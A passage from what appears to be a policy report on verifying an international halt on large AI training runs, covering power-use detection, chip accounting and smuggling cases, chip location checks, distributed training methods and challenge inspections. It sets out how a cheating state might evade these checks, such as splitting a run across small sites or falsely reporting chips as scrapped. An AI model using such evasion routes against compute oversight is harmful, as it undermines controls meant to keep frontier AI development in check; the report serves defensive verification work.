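| Chelan County, United States | 28 mines by March 2018 | Unknown | The utility watched for sustained high use, among other methods |
| Kazakhstan | 106 mining farms | About 240 kW each | Unknown |
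| Jiangsu, China | 4,502 internet addresses used for mining | About 2.4 kW each | Internet traffic, not electricity data |

The average cryptocurrency farm found in Kazakhstan used only about as much power as 150 H100s, so the authorities can find loads much smaller than a 2-megawatt cluster. But the sources often omit how the authorities found the farms, and the engineers in Dagestan were running an experiment in villages they already suspected. According to one Russian report, tracing an illegal cryptocurrency mine takes several weeks to several months.

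Many mines also escape detection. Iran seized 240,000 machines over three years, with a combined load of about 800 megawatts, but an official at the state grid company estimated that 700,000 more were still using about 2,000 megawatts. In June 2021, the grid company in China's Sichuan province flagged 26 mining projects for closure. Researchers at Cambridge found almost no Bitcoin mining in China that August, but the country's share of the world total was 22% in September, which they took as a sign of extensive underground mining.

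In almost all of these cases, the utility searched because it was losing money. It has no such reason to investigate a data center that pays the commercial rate on time, so a regulator would have to order the search. A government can do that when it suspects a company on its own territory, but in a worldwide halt the suspect may be the government that owns the utility.

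## Missing chips and unusual purchases

A government that owns the utility can withhold meter readings, but it has less control over records of where its AI chips came from. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's AI chips, and American companies design and sell most of them. With those companies' records, a verifier can compare the number of chips that have left the factories with the number inspectors can find. If some are missing, they may be in a hidden data center.

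### Subtracting the chips that inspectors can find

The calculation is:

unaccounted-for chips = chips produced − chips at declared sites − chips in storage or transit − chips scrapped

Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million were operating. The second figure assumes a three-month delay between sale and use. On that assumption, 4 million H100-equivalents were in warehouses, on trucks or in unfinished data centers, enough for 250 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP.

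Nobody has counted the world's chips site by site, so apart from the 20 million, the numbers in this example are invented.

| H100-equivalents | If production records are right | If real production was 1% higher |
|---|---|---|
| Produced | 20.0 million | 20.2 million |
| At declared sites | 15.8 million | 15.8 million |
| In storage or transit | 3.9 million | 3.9 million |
| Scrapped | 0.2 million | 0.2 million |
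| Unaccounted for | 100,000 | 300,000 |

An error of 1% in the total adds 200,000 H100-equivalents to the count of missing chips. A training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 16,000 H100s for 180 days, and one of 10^27 needs 160,000, so the error alone is large enough to hide either. To rule out a cluster of 16,000, the verifier would have to know the total to within 0.08%. A run at the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP needs only 160 H100s for the same period, or one in every 125,000.

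The same percentage error also amounts to more chips each year. World computing capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate it would reach about 52 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and a 1% error would be about 520,000.

Public estimates are uncertain by far more than 1%. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* relies on company earnings, analysts' estimates and news reports, and most of its 90% confidence intervals span a factor of about two. Even for Nvidia, which discloses the most, Epoch AI puts sales of the H100 and the similar H200 in the last quarter of 2024 at between 580,000 and 797,000. In April 2026, Epoch AI also found that it had overstated its world total by about a million H100-equivalents, or 5%, because it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from a category of other owners.

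A treaty verifier could do much better with the manufacturers' own records, especially if they include serial numbers, because it could then look for particular chips instead of comparing two very large totals. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a scheme in which inspectors would pick serial numbers at random from a site's register and the operator would have to produce those chips. Sites would also have to keep each chip for a minimum period, so that an operator couldn't always claim that the chip had just been shipped elsewhere.

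Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a small random sample of the register. If 16,000 of 20 million registered chips had disappeared, checking 3,700 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Inspectors would have to follow up, because one missing chip might only be a clerical error. The checks also cover only registered chips, so they would not reveal any that a factory made without recording them.

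Scrapped chips are another weak point, because an owner could report chips as destroyed and keep them. AI chips probably last three to six years, according to Epoch AI, which does not subtract old ones from its totals. The Nvidia and Google chips in its data for 2022 add up to about 280,000 H100-equivalents. If owners falsely claimed to have destroyed them all and the verifier believed it, they could use the chips for a hidden training run of 10^27 FLOP. Baker suggests having inspectors and cameras present when chips are destroyed, or making owners store old chips until they are obsolete. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also let governments buy broken chips so that nobody repairs them.

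Concentrated ownership makes chips easier to count. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The remaining 29%, about 5.8 million H100-equivalents, was spread across many more owners.

### Why track chips instead of data centers

One of Scher and Thiergart's three arguments for tracking chips is that a verifier may not be able to find the relevant buildings. If many clusters of 5,000 chips can work together on one model, a state only has to hide small sites, and they think it probably could if it had the chips. AI chips look much like other computer hardware. The newest ones may need distinctive liquid cooling, but some powerful chips, including some H100s, can be air-cooled.

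They also argue that chips are closer to what a halt regulates. In 2024, more than 80% of the electricity used in data centers went to computing other than AI. Inspectors who visited every large data center would spend most of their time in buildings without AI chips. Some of those buildings run governments' classified networks, so states would resist the visits. Once inside, inspectors would still have to look for AI chips.

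The last argument is that few factories can make the chips. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that are needed to produce AI chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, reports that the supply chain is still narrow. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all leading AI chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. ASML in the Netherlands alone makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Monitoring these companies is far easier than searching every industrial building in a country.

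Scher and Thiergart also recommend monitoring data center construction. They think watching data centers may be enough for a regulator checking companies in its own country, but they consider chip tracking more important when one state has to verify another's compliance.

### Chips that the records may miss

The method works best when it follows each chip from the factory, but companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents without such tracking by the end of 2025. To find these chips, Scher and colleagues would collect several years of sales records from chip designers and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Foreign inspectors could check samples of the records. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified government projects bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. But a sales record identifies only the first buyer, and the chips may have changed hands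 since.

China also has its own supply chain, which developed after US export controls restricted Huawei's access to TSMC. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, cites an estimate of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents. The B300 is one of Nvidia's newest chips, and if each counts as about 2.5 H100s, the estimate equals 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. This is small by world standards, but between 4% and 10% of it would be enough for a secret training run of 10^26 FLOP.

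Huawei's output is also harder to estimate. Epoch AI can check its Nvidia figures against reported revenue, but it has no similar model for Huawei and warns readers not to take its uncertainty intervals for Huawei too literally. A verifier who knew Nvidia's production exactly could still be wrong about China's total by more than the size of a secret cluster. Epoch AI found that Huawei now supplies more of China's AI computing power than Nvidia does, measured by the chips' rated speeds, so this uncertainty matters more than it used to.

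A state might also conceal production deliberately. Baker considers how inspectors could detect this in three situations:

- A declared factory reports too few chips. Inspectors could install instruments on the machines, monitor everything that leaves the building, and compare reported output with purchases of materials.
- A declared factory contains undeclared machines. Inspectors could check the building against its design and look for hidden rooms.
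- The whole factory is secret. Satellites might spot the construction, and suppliers' records might show who bought the machines and materials.

Most of these checks have close equivalents in nuclear arms control. That is a good reason to think states could accept them, but nobody has tried them in a chip factory. They also depend on access to Chinese factories and suppliers, and American sales records cannot replace that access.

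### Smuggling as a test of chip tracking

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Officials and journalists have since looked for chips that reached China illegally, and their results are the best available test of how well people can track chips after a sale.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) made a similar estimate for 2024, and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, extended that work to 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs to require sellers to know their customers, because otherwise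 it cannot know how China uses the chips.

| Estimate | Period | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

Epoch AI made two estimates of the number of chips diverted to China. The first used evidence from the export side, where alleged diversions totaled about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch adjusted this total for false reports and for chips that never arrived, then assumed that investigators had found between 10% and 80% of the trade, with a median of 25%. This gave an estimate of 530,000. The second used evidence from the Chinese side. Epoch multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell, added an allowance for deals without middlemen, and got 700,000.

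The two results agree fairly well, considering how little data there is. But the assumed detection rate is based partly on rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because nobody has measured it for chips. Epoch AI also combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, which makes the final interval narrower without adding evidence. The method for the Chinese end follows CNAS's, so the estimates in the table are not independent. CNAS researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, implying a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but they called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

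The uncertainty hardly matters for a halt, because even the low end of Epoch AI's range, 290,000, would be enough for 18 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP. A verifier who counted only China's legal imports and domestic production would have missed all of this computing power.

These totals stop at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. In April 2026, it suggested that the exposure of several large operations might reduce the flow, but it gave no figure for 2026.

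### How the diversions came to light

| Case | Alleged size | Source of the evidence | Delay before the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents | Criminal investigation | About a year for shipments in April and May 2025 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 chips, or 111,000 H100-equivalents | Import records and Nvidia's site counts | Up to two years or more |
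| Dealers in China, April–July 2025 | Over $1 billion, or about 44,000 H100-equivalents | Reporting by the *Financial Times* | Up to about three months |
| Trade through Malaysia, 2024–2025 | About $3 billion | Customs records from both countries | At least eight months |
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | Plea deal | Not stated |

The Supermicro case is the largest prosecution in Epoch AI's list. The US Department of Justice alleges that several employees of the American server maker sold $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company, which sent many on to China through brokers. The indictment specifies $510 million worth that reached China in April and May 2025. No court has yet tested these claims. According to prosecutors, the front company had nowhere to store or use so much equipment. Eighty thousand chips of those types would need over 100 megawatts, so comparing the buyer's orders with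 its electricity supply could have exposed the problem early.

The Commerce Department's export control bureau was suspicious enough to put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the indictment appeared. A verifier with access to such government information would therefore learn of some diversions sooner than the table suggests.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the closest real example of estimating missing chips by subtracting those found from those imported. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips from 2023 to November 2025, according to Bloomberg. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 or so might have been smuggled, but they could also have been in storage or in transit, and Epoch AI allows that none may have reached China. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, says Megaspeed's complex ownership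 may have links to China.

Comparing two countries' customs records can also reveal possible smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. Such gaps can also arise innocently, for example when goods travel through a third country and the two customs services record the route differently. C4ADS, which also traced diverted chips through open records, thinks its findings almost certainly understate the trade because it covered only six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly.

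Other evidence came from the smugglers. Reporters interviewed dealers and saw sales contracts and photographs of the chips. In May 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut 2026) described cases that came to light through private messages.

The delays are a serious problem for a halt because a secret training run could finish in six months, and a discovery after a year would come too late to prevent it. Late evidence is still useful if the halt lasts for years. Epoch AI notes that catching a repeat smuggler can reveal earlier deals, and the chips may still be in use when investigators trace them.

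Epoch AI's full list of alleged diversions has 12 cases, from a college student's six chips to the 80,000 in the Supermicro case. Nobody knows how much smuggling investigators have missed, which is a major reason Epoch AI's range is so wide.

The smuggling estimates are good evidence that large numbers of chips can go missing under ordinary export controls, but weaker evidence about what a treaty with inspections would miss. Selling these chips is legal inside China, and dealers advertise them, so reporters can find sellers in a way they could not if China were enforcing a treaty at home. A Chinese government that sincerely enforced a halt could also close much of the market, while one that wanted to cheat could buy or make chips through a few trusted organizations that never advertise.

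### Other purchases that can reveal a site

Building a hidden data center takes more than chips, and some of the other purchases may be easier to notice. Baker proposes monitoring sales of the equipment used to build and run data centers, as nuclear inspectors already do with equipment for nuclear programs.

| Purchase | What it might reveal | Why it might be innocent |
|---|---|---|
| High-bandwidth memory | Secret production of AI chips | Legal chipmakers need it too |
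| Fast switches and optical cables | Large numbers of chips connected into a cluster | Cloud and telecom companies buy them |
| Liquid-cooling equipment | Racks of recent AI chips | Supercomputers and other servers use it |
| Large transformers | A new load of many megawatts | Factories and utilities buy them |
| Payments of hundreds of millions of dollars | A bulk purchase of chips or servers | Large companies often make them |

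Tracking sales of high-bandwidth memory is most useful for checking for secret chip factories, which would need to order it separately. A hidden data center would not, because finished H100s come with the memory attached. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 16,000 such chips would need about 1.3 million gigabytes. Since three companies make most of the supply, inspectors could use their sales records to estimate the most chips an unreported factory might have produced. That estimate would become less reliable as Chinese production grows, because memory that China makes itself would not appear in those records.

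Networking equipment is a more direct sign of a cluster. The earlier cost estimates add 23% for networking, so $500 million worth of chips would need about $115 million of it. A cloud company could use equipment on that scale, but an ordinary factory has little use for it. Electrical transformers are less distinctive. A 20-megawatt site needs large ones, but so do hundreds of ordinary industrial sites in the United States alone.

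Unusual purchases are more convincing evidence of a hidden site when they appear together. A metals company might have a good reason to buy transformers or cooling equipment, but if it also bought fast network switches and paid $500 million to a server dealer, the verifier would have grounds to ask for a visit. Buyers can split orders among several companies, so the verifier would need to connect records from different suppliers and banks.

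Nuclear inspectors have found useful contradictions in this kind of paperwork. Syria told the International Atomic Energy Agency that a material was for shielded radiation rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. A mismatch like this gives inspectors a specific question that the state has to answer, though it doesn't prove that a secret facility exists.

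A large order can also lead the seller to investigate, though this does not always stop a diversion. In one case, a broker arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese electrical appliance company, and its size triggered a mandatory visit from Nvidia staff to confirm that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still lists the order's 2,400 chips among alleged diversions.

### Chips that report their location

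Verifiers would have less to reconstruct from paperwork if each chip could prove where it was. Scher and Thiergart describe a system in which a chip exchanges messages with servers at known places around the world. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret digital key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so:

distance from server ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

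A reply after 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is within 1,500 kilometers. Signals in optical fiber travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum, which reduces the limit to roughly 1,000 kilometers. Traffic and processing can delay a reply, making a chip appear farther away than it is, but not closer. The verifier can narrow the location to a region by combining the limits from several servers. This could confirm that a chip has stayed in the right country without revealing which building it is in.

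If someone extracted a chip's key, another device could respond in the chip's place from an approved location. Scher and Thiergart therefore want stronger protection against tampering, either in new chips or in a second processor attached to existing ones. A chip without a network connection cannot respond. The verifier would know that it had stopped responding, but not whether it had broken, been moved or been added to a hidden cluster.

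Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing chips lacked the firmware, or built-in control software, needed for tracking. Manufacturers could add it through an update, but owners could refuse to install it. The treaty draft suggests combining location tracking with security fixes to encourage owners to install the update. It rates firmware tracking as only somewhat useful, and only for clusters of about 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, because a determined state could probably defeat the security of today's chips. It rates supply-chain tracking as very useful to foreign verifiers for all clusters of at least 16 H100-equivalents.

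US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would require location checks on advanced chips for export, and would require exporters to tell the government if they learn that someone has diverted their chips or tampered with them. A rule limited to exports would not cover chips that stay in the United States, where 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up, or chips that Huawei makes in China.

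A requirement that applied only to new chips would also take time to cover most of the world's supply. If capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, chips sold before 2026 will make up only about 15% of the total by the end of 2027. Those older chips would still amount to about 20 million H100-equivalents, minus any that owners had scrapped.

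## Training runs spread over many small sites

A verifier who learns that chips are missing may have to look for them in more than one building. Until recently, a large training run needed its chips close together, which is why verifiers look for big data centers. Newer methods let groups of chips work on the same run from far apart, so a run could in principle use many sites that are each hard to notice. How much this weakens a halt depends on how well the methods work for large models and how much the extra sites cost.

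### Why developers kept their chips together

Developers usually give each group of chips its own copy of the model and a different share of the training examples. After every step, the groups average the corrections they calculated and apply the same update, so the copies stay identical. This is called data parallelism. The largest models don't fit on one chip, so developers also divide each copy among many chips, which have to exchange results even more often.

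All of this needs very fast connections. Chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and chips in different servers exchange tens of gigabytes per second, according to *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report from the company Pluralis Research. Internet links carry only hundreds of megabits per second, and a round trip over them takes thousands of times longer than one inside a data center.

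Every chip has to finish its part of a training step before the next step can begin, so one failure can stop the whole run. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s. Such failures are easier to handle when the developer owns all the chips and keeps spares nearby.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, using ordinary data parallelism over home connections. At a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second, exchanging the corrections for a single step would take about eight days. The model's training took around 235,000 steps, so the run would last about 5,000 years.

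### Exchanging updates less often

The solution is to let each group train alone for many steps before it contacts the others. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, trace this idea to local SGD, a method with roots in work from 1993, and to federated averaging, from 2017. SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, the basic procedure for adjusting a model's parameters. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind adapted the idea to language models and called their method DiLoCo, for "distributed low-communication". It works in rounds:

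1. Every site starts with the same parameters, *θ*.
2. Each site trains its own copy on different data for *H* steps, without contacting the others.
3. The sites calculate how far their parameters have moved and take the average, Δ = (1/*M*) Σ (*θ* − *θ*ₘ). Here *M* is the number of sites and *θ*ₘ is what site *m* has after its *H* steps.
4. They subtract a multiple of Δ from *θ*, add part of the movement from earlier rounds, and start again from the result.

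If *H* is 500, the sites communicate 500 times less often than in ordinary training. Epoch AI reports that DiLoCo's developers found only a small loss in performance at that setting. A later version sends the parameters at lower precision and in portions while training continues. Together, these changes reduce the required connection speed by a factor of about 100.

Both versions still make fast sites wait for slow ones. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed the wait by having a central program collect updates from whichever groups of chips are ready. In a simulation of the failures expected among 1.2 million chips, eight separate groups spent 88% of the time on useful work, compared with 58% for a standard run that could recover automatically. The real experiments used thousands of chips, so the method's behavior at the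 larger scale is a prediction.

### The largest runs so far

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that train across their own data centers from communities that pool computers over the internet. Google is in the first group. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, using connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing links between data centers can provide. In tests of the method, models scored 64.1% on average, compared with 64.4% for conventionally trained models.

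The largest training run over the internet produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. Up to 20 participants trained it at a time, each with at least eight B200 chips (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). The participants trained separately for 20 minutes, then spent 70 seconds exchanging compressed updates, so communication took about 5% of the time. The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which dates from 2023. It did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests.

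Avraham and colleagues used mostly consumer hardware for their own run, Pluralis-8B. They divided the model so that no participant held all of it, and 330 contributors' machines joined and left over 40 days. For the same rated computing power, the network processed 63% as much text as a conventional H100 cluster would have.

A common rule estimates the size of such runs from the number of parameters and the number of tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

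FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The table also includes two earlier internet runs, INTELLECT-1 and Consilience.

| Run | Year | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Times smaller than 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 1,700 |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 350 |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 210 |
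| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 3,900 |

If Nesov's guess of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Claude Fable 5.0 is right, Covenant-72B used about 600 times less computing than a recent leading model. But it used nearly half of the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, so whether internet training already threatens a halt depends heavily on where the halt's limit is set. The treaty would still have required every participant to register their equipment, because eight B200s equal about 18 H100s, which is above the limit of 16.

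### Losses that grow with the number of sites

While the sites train separately, their copies of the model drift apart, and averaging them does not fully correct this. Charles and colleagues measured the effect by comparing DiLoCo with ordinary data parallelism on the same amount of text. The table shows the difference in pre-training loss, so a positive number means DiLoCo did worse.

| Model size (parameters) | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
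|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not reported |

The penalty grows with the number of copies and mostly shrinks as models get larger. With four copies, though, it rose from 0.18% at 4 billion parameters to 0.29% at 10 billion, so it may not keep shrinking. Charles and colleagues predicted the best settings for those two sizes instead of searching for them, which could explain the rise.

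These percentages look small, but a developer needs a lot of extra computing to reduce the loss by 1%. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the computing, so the run needs 1.5 times as much for the same result. Extending the trend to 10,000 sites gives a factor of six. Both figures fit a simple formula:

extra computing factor ≈ *M*^0.195

Charles and colleagues also fitted a formula to their results, in which loss is proportional to *N*^−0.0985 × *M*^0.0116 for a model with *N* parameters. If the amount of text grows in proportion to the model, computing grows as *N*² and the factor becomes *M*^0.24, which is 1.6 for eight sites and about 9 for 10,000. The two estimates agree well up to eight copies, the most the experiments tested, but differ by half at 10,000.

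Better methods could also lower the penalty. Douillard, Rush and colleagues changed how the updates are averaged, and with eight groups, their models of up to 9 billion parameters matched conventionally trained ones.

### Linking 23 large data centers

Large companies have a different reason to split their training runs. Few places can supply enough electricity for them. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* examines a 10-gigawatt run spread across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near a gas plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber would connect them. In about 100 days, the sites could complete a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, roughly 100 times the size of Grok 4's.

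This plan uses ordinary data parallelism, so the sites have to exchange corrections after every step. Epoch AI estimates that a step would take 4.8 seconds and allows a quarter of a second for each exchange. Light would travel the length of the fiber in only 24 milliseconds. The amount of data is a bigger problem than the distance, because the imagined model has 72 trillion parameters. Each link would have to carry 6 million gigabits per second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable. Even so, the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of constructing the data centers, and the exchanges would delay the run by at most five days.

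Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get the power. A long-distance network between sites adds points of failure, complicates the software and requires permits in many places. But requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid can take over 55 months, and utilities may prefer several smaller customers to one very large one. It therefore expects companies to split runs mainly at scales above 10 gigawatts.

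Such a network would be a poor way to hide a training run. Epoch AI's satellite catalog may miss many data centers under 100 megawatts, but even the network's smallest site would draw 300 megawatts, and workers would have to bury thousands of kilometers of cable. If companies routinely connect distant data centers for permitted work, though, verifiers will no longer be able to treat fast links between sites as a sign that something is wrong.

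### How far internet training could grow

Training over ordinary internet connections needs no new cables, but it still needs chips. Epoch AI found that the computation used in the largest such runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued from the end of 2025, internet training would match frontier training in five and a half years.

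Epoch AI doubts that the trend can last that long, and considers it unlikely that such projects will gather a frontier amount of computing this decade. It compares today's networks with two earlier projects that pooled many people's computers. At its peak, folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins, had enough computing power for a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. The equipment behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, which could pay for a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. These comparisons suggest that internet runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger than they are now. Epoch AI thinks bandwidth, the capacity of the connections, is unlikely to stop them.

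A halt would change this comparison because the frontier would stop moving. At twentyfold growth a year, a successor to Covenant-72B would reach 10^26 FLOP in less than two years. But Covenant-72B used only eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, which came about 15 months earlier. That is closer to fivefold growth a year, which would put 10^26 FLOP over three years away. A halt would also ban these runs, and a verifier would know about the existing projects because they recruit participants in public. A cheating government would not need volunteers, but it would need chips that inspectors had not counted.

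### The draft treaty's limit on memory

In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues try to cover scattered training through the definition of a cluster. The treaty would require registration of any cluster with more computing capacity or more memory than 16 H100s. A cluster includes chips in the same place, chips whose servers have connections adding up to more than 25 gigabits per second, and any chips networked to work on a task together.

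The threshold was set at 25 gigabits per second because that is faster than internet connections outside data centers, so ordinary people would not break the rule by accident. At the time, slower connections also seemed inadequate for serious training. The demonstrated runs have weakened that second reason, since Google's connections carried at most 5 gigabits per second. The rule on chips that work together still forbids a scattered run, but an inspector who found one small site could not tell from its size that it was part of a larger run.

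The first version of the definition counted only computing capacity. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), a modelling paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found that small unregistered sites could together exceed existing compute thresholds, though the cost would rise sharply. MIRI therefore added a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount on 16 H100s.

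Memory matters because a site normally holds a complete copy of the model it is training. With less memory, it must either train a smaller model, which limits quality, or split the model across several sites, which requires much more communication. In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* estimated that the new limit would nearly double the cost of a secret run and require five times as many sites. The later paper kept the fivefold increase but put the extra cost at roughly 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Both estimates come from a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried.

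An extra 50% would probably not deter a government that had already decided to break the treaty. The larger number of sites helps a verifier more, because each site needs a building, a power supply and people to maintain it.

The treaty could set the limits even lower, and Scher and colleagues mention eight H100-equivalents as a possibility, but lower limits would be harder to enforce. They think clusters of 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

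### Smaller sites, but more of them

Splitting a run makes each site less visible and the whole project larger. The earlier estimates put a run of 10^26 FLOP at 16,000 H100s for 180 days. With eight sites and Epoch AI's factor of 1.5, the figures change as follows:

| | One site | Eight sites |
|---|---|---|
| H100s in total | 16,000 | 24,000 |
| Price of the chips | $500 million | $750 million |
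| Power in total | 19 MW | 29 MW |
| Power per site | 19 MW | 3.6 MW |

Satellites and power records would be less likely to reveal each of the eight sites, since each uses a fifth as much electricity and gives off a fifth as much heat. Anyone counting chips or following payments would have about 50% more to find.

The number of sites also matters because a verifier may need to find only one. If each of eight sites has an independent 10% chance of being discovered, the verifier has a 57% chance of finding at least one. Splitting the run therefore lowers the cheat's risk of discovery only if a single large site would be more than 57% likely to be found. The sites are not really independent, because the same supplier or engineer may know about several of them, so one discovery is more likely to expose the rest. But a verifier who finds a small site may not recognize it as part of a training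 run.

MIRI expects a large scattered training run under the treaty to need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. It thinks such an operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret, partly because any of the technicians might report it. That is reasonable for so many sites, but nobody has measured how likely a report is, and a run with a few dozen larger sites would involve far fewer people.

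### Is the danger overstated?

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study how governments can regulate computing, think fears about scattered training are exaggerated. They told Transformer, for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, that only about a dozen companies own data centers with enough computing for frontier models, even across several locations. Governments can monitor those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers know who rents large amounts of computing. According to the article, anyone who made the sites small enough to escape notice would still have to connect them with a lot of fiber, which would require visible construction.

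The argument about ownership still holds, and it is strongest for a regulator watching domestic companies. The argument about fiber has weakened. When the article appeared, the largest model trained with DiLoCo had 10 billion parameters. Covenant-72B, which is seven times larger, has since been trained over ordinary internet connections, although no one has trained a frontier model this way.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that if distributed training keeps scaling, verifiers could lose the ability to detect frontier runs by physical means within a decade. It also cites warnings that restrictions on networking are becoming less useful, since training can now work with a hundredth of the bandwidth. That would weaken both the search for hidden sites and the proposal to limit communication between groups of chips at declared ones.

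Reinforcement learning may make it practical sooner to spread training over many small sites, because separate computers can generate a model's attempts at tasks with little communication. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-1, has already used more than 800 machines to generate attempts for INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters. The machines that produced the attempts did four times as much computing as those that updated the model, according to Epoch AI. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that the effect of the shift to reinforcement learning is highly uncertain because the method is less well understood than pre-training.

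## Informants, intelligence and inspections of suspected sites

Satellite images, electricity records and chip counts can lead a verifier to a building, but they seldom show what is inside. To find out, the verifier has to send inspectors or hear from someone who has been there. Nuclear and chemical inspectors have worked this way for decades. Their cases are the best evidence on how inspectors prove a suspected violation, how long that takes and how it can go wrong.

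### From a suspicion to a visit

Suppose electricity records suggest that a metals plant uses 20 megawatts more than it needs for its output. The verifier first asks the government for an explanation. Even a false answer can help, because it has to include details that the verifier can check. Baker reports that Iran once told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that a suspected location had been inactive during a certain period, but satellite images contradicted this.

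If the explanation is unconvincing, Baker and colleagues suggest escalating in steps. The verifier could focus its analysts, satellites and interviews on the suspected organization, then ask for more access than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, it could demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. That would stop a forbidden run at a declared site, but a run at a hidden site could continue, so the verifier would still need to visit the plant.

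Inspectors on such a visit, called a challenge inspection, have a simpler job than those at a declared site. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an undeclared cluster above the size limit is itself a violation, so inspectors only have to find the chips, not work out what they were computing. They could then use the serial numbers to trace the chips through the manufacturer's records to the first buyer. If the racks were empty, inspectors could still ask why a metals plant had network cables and cooling for thousands of servers.

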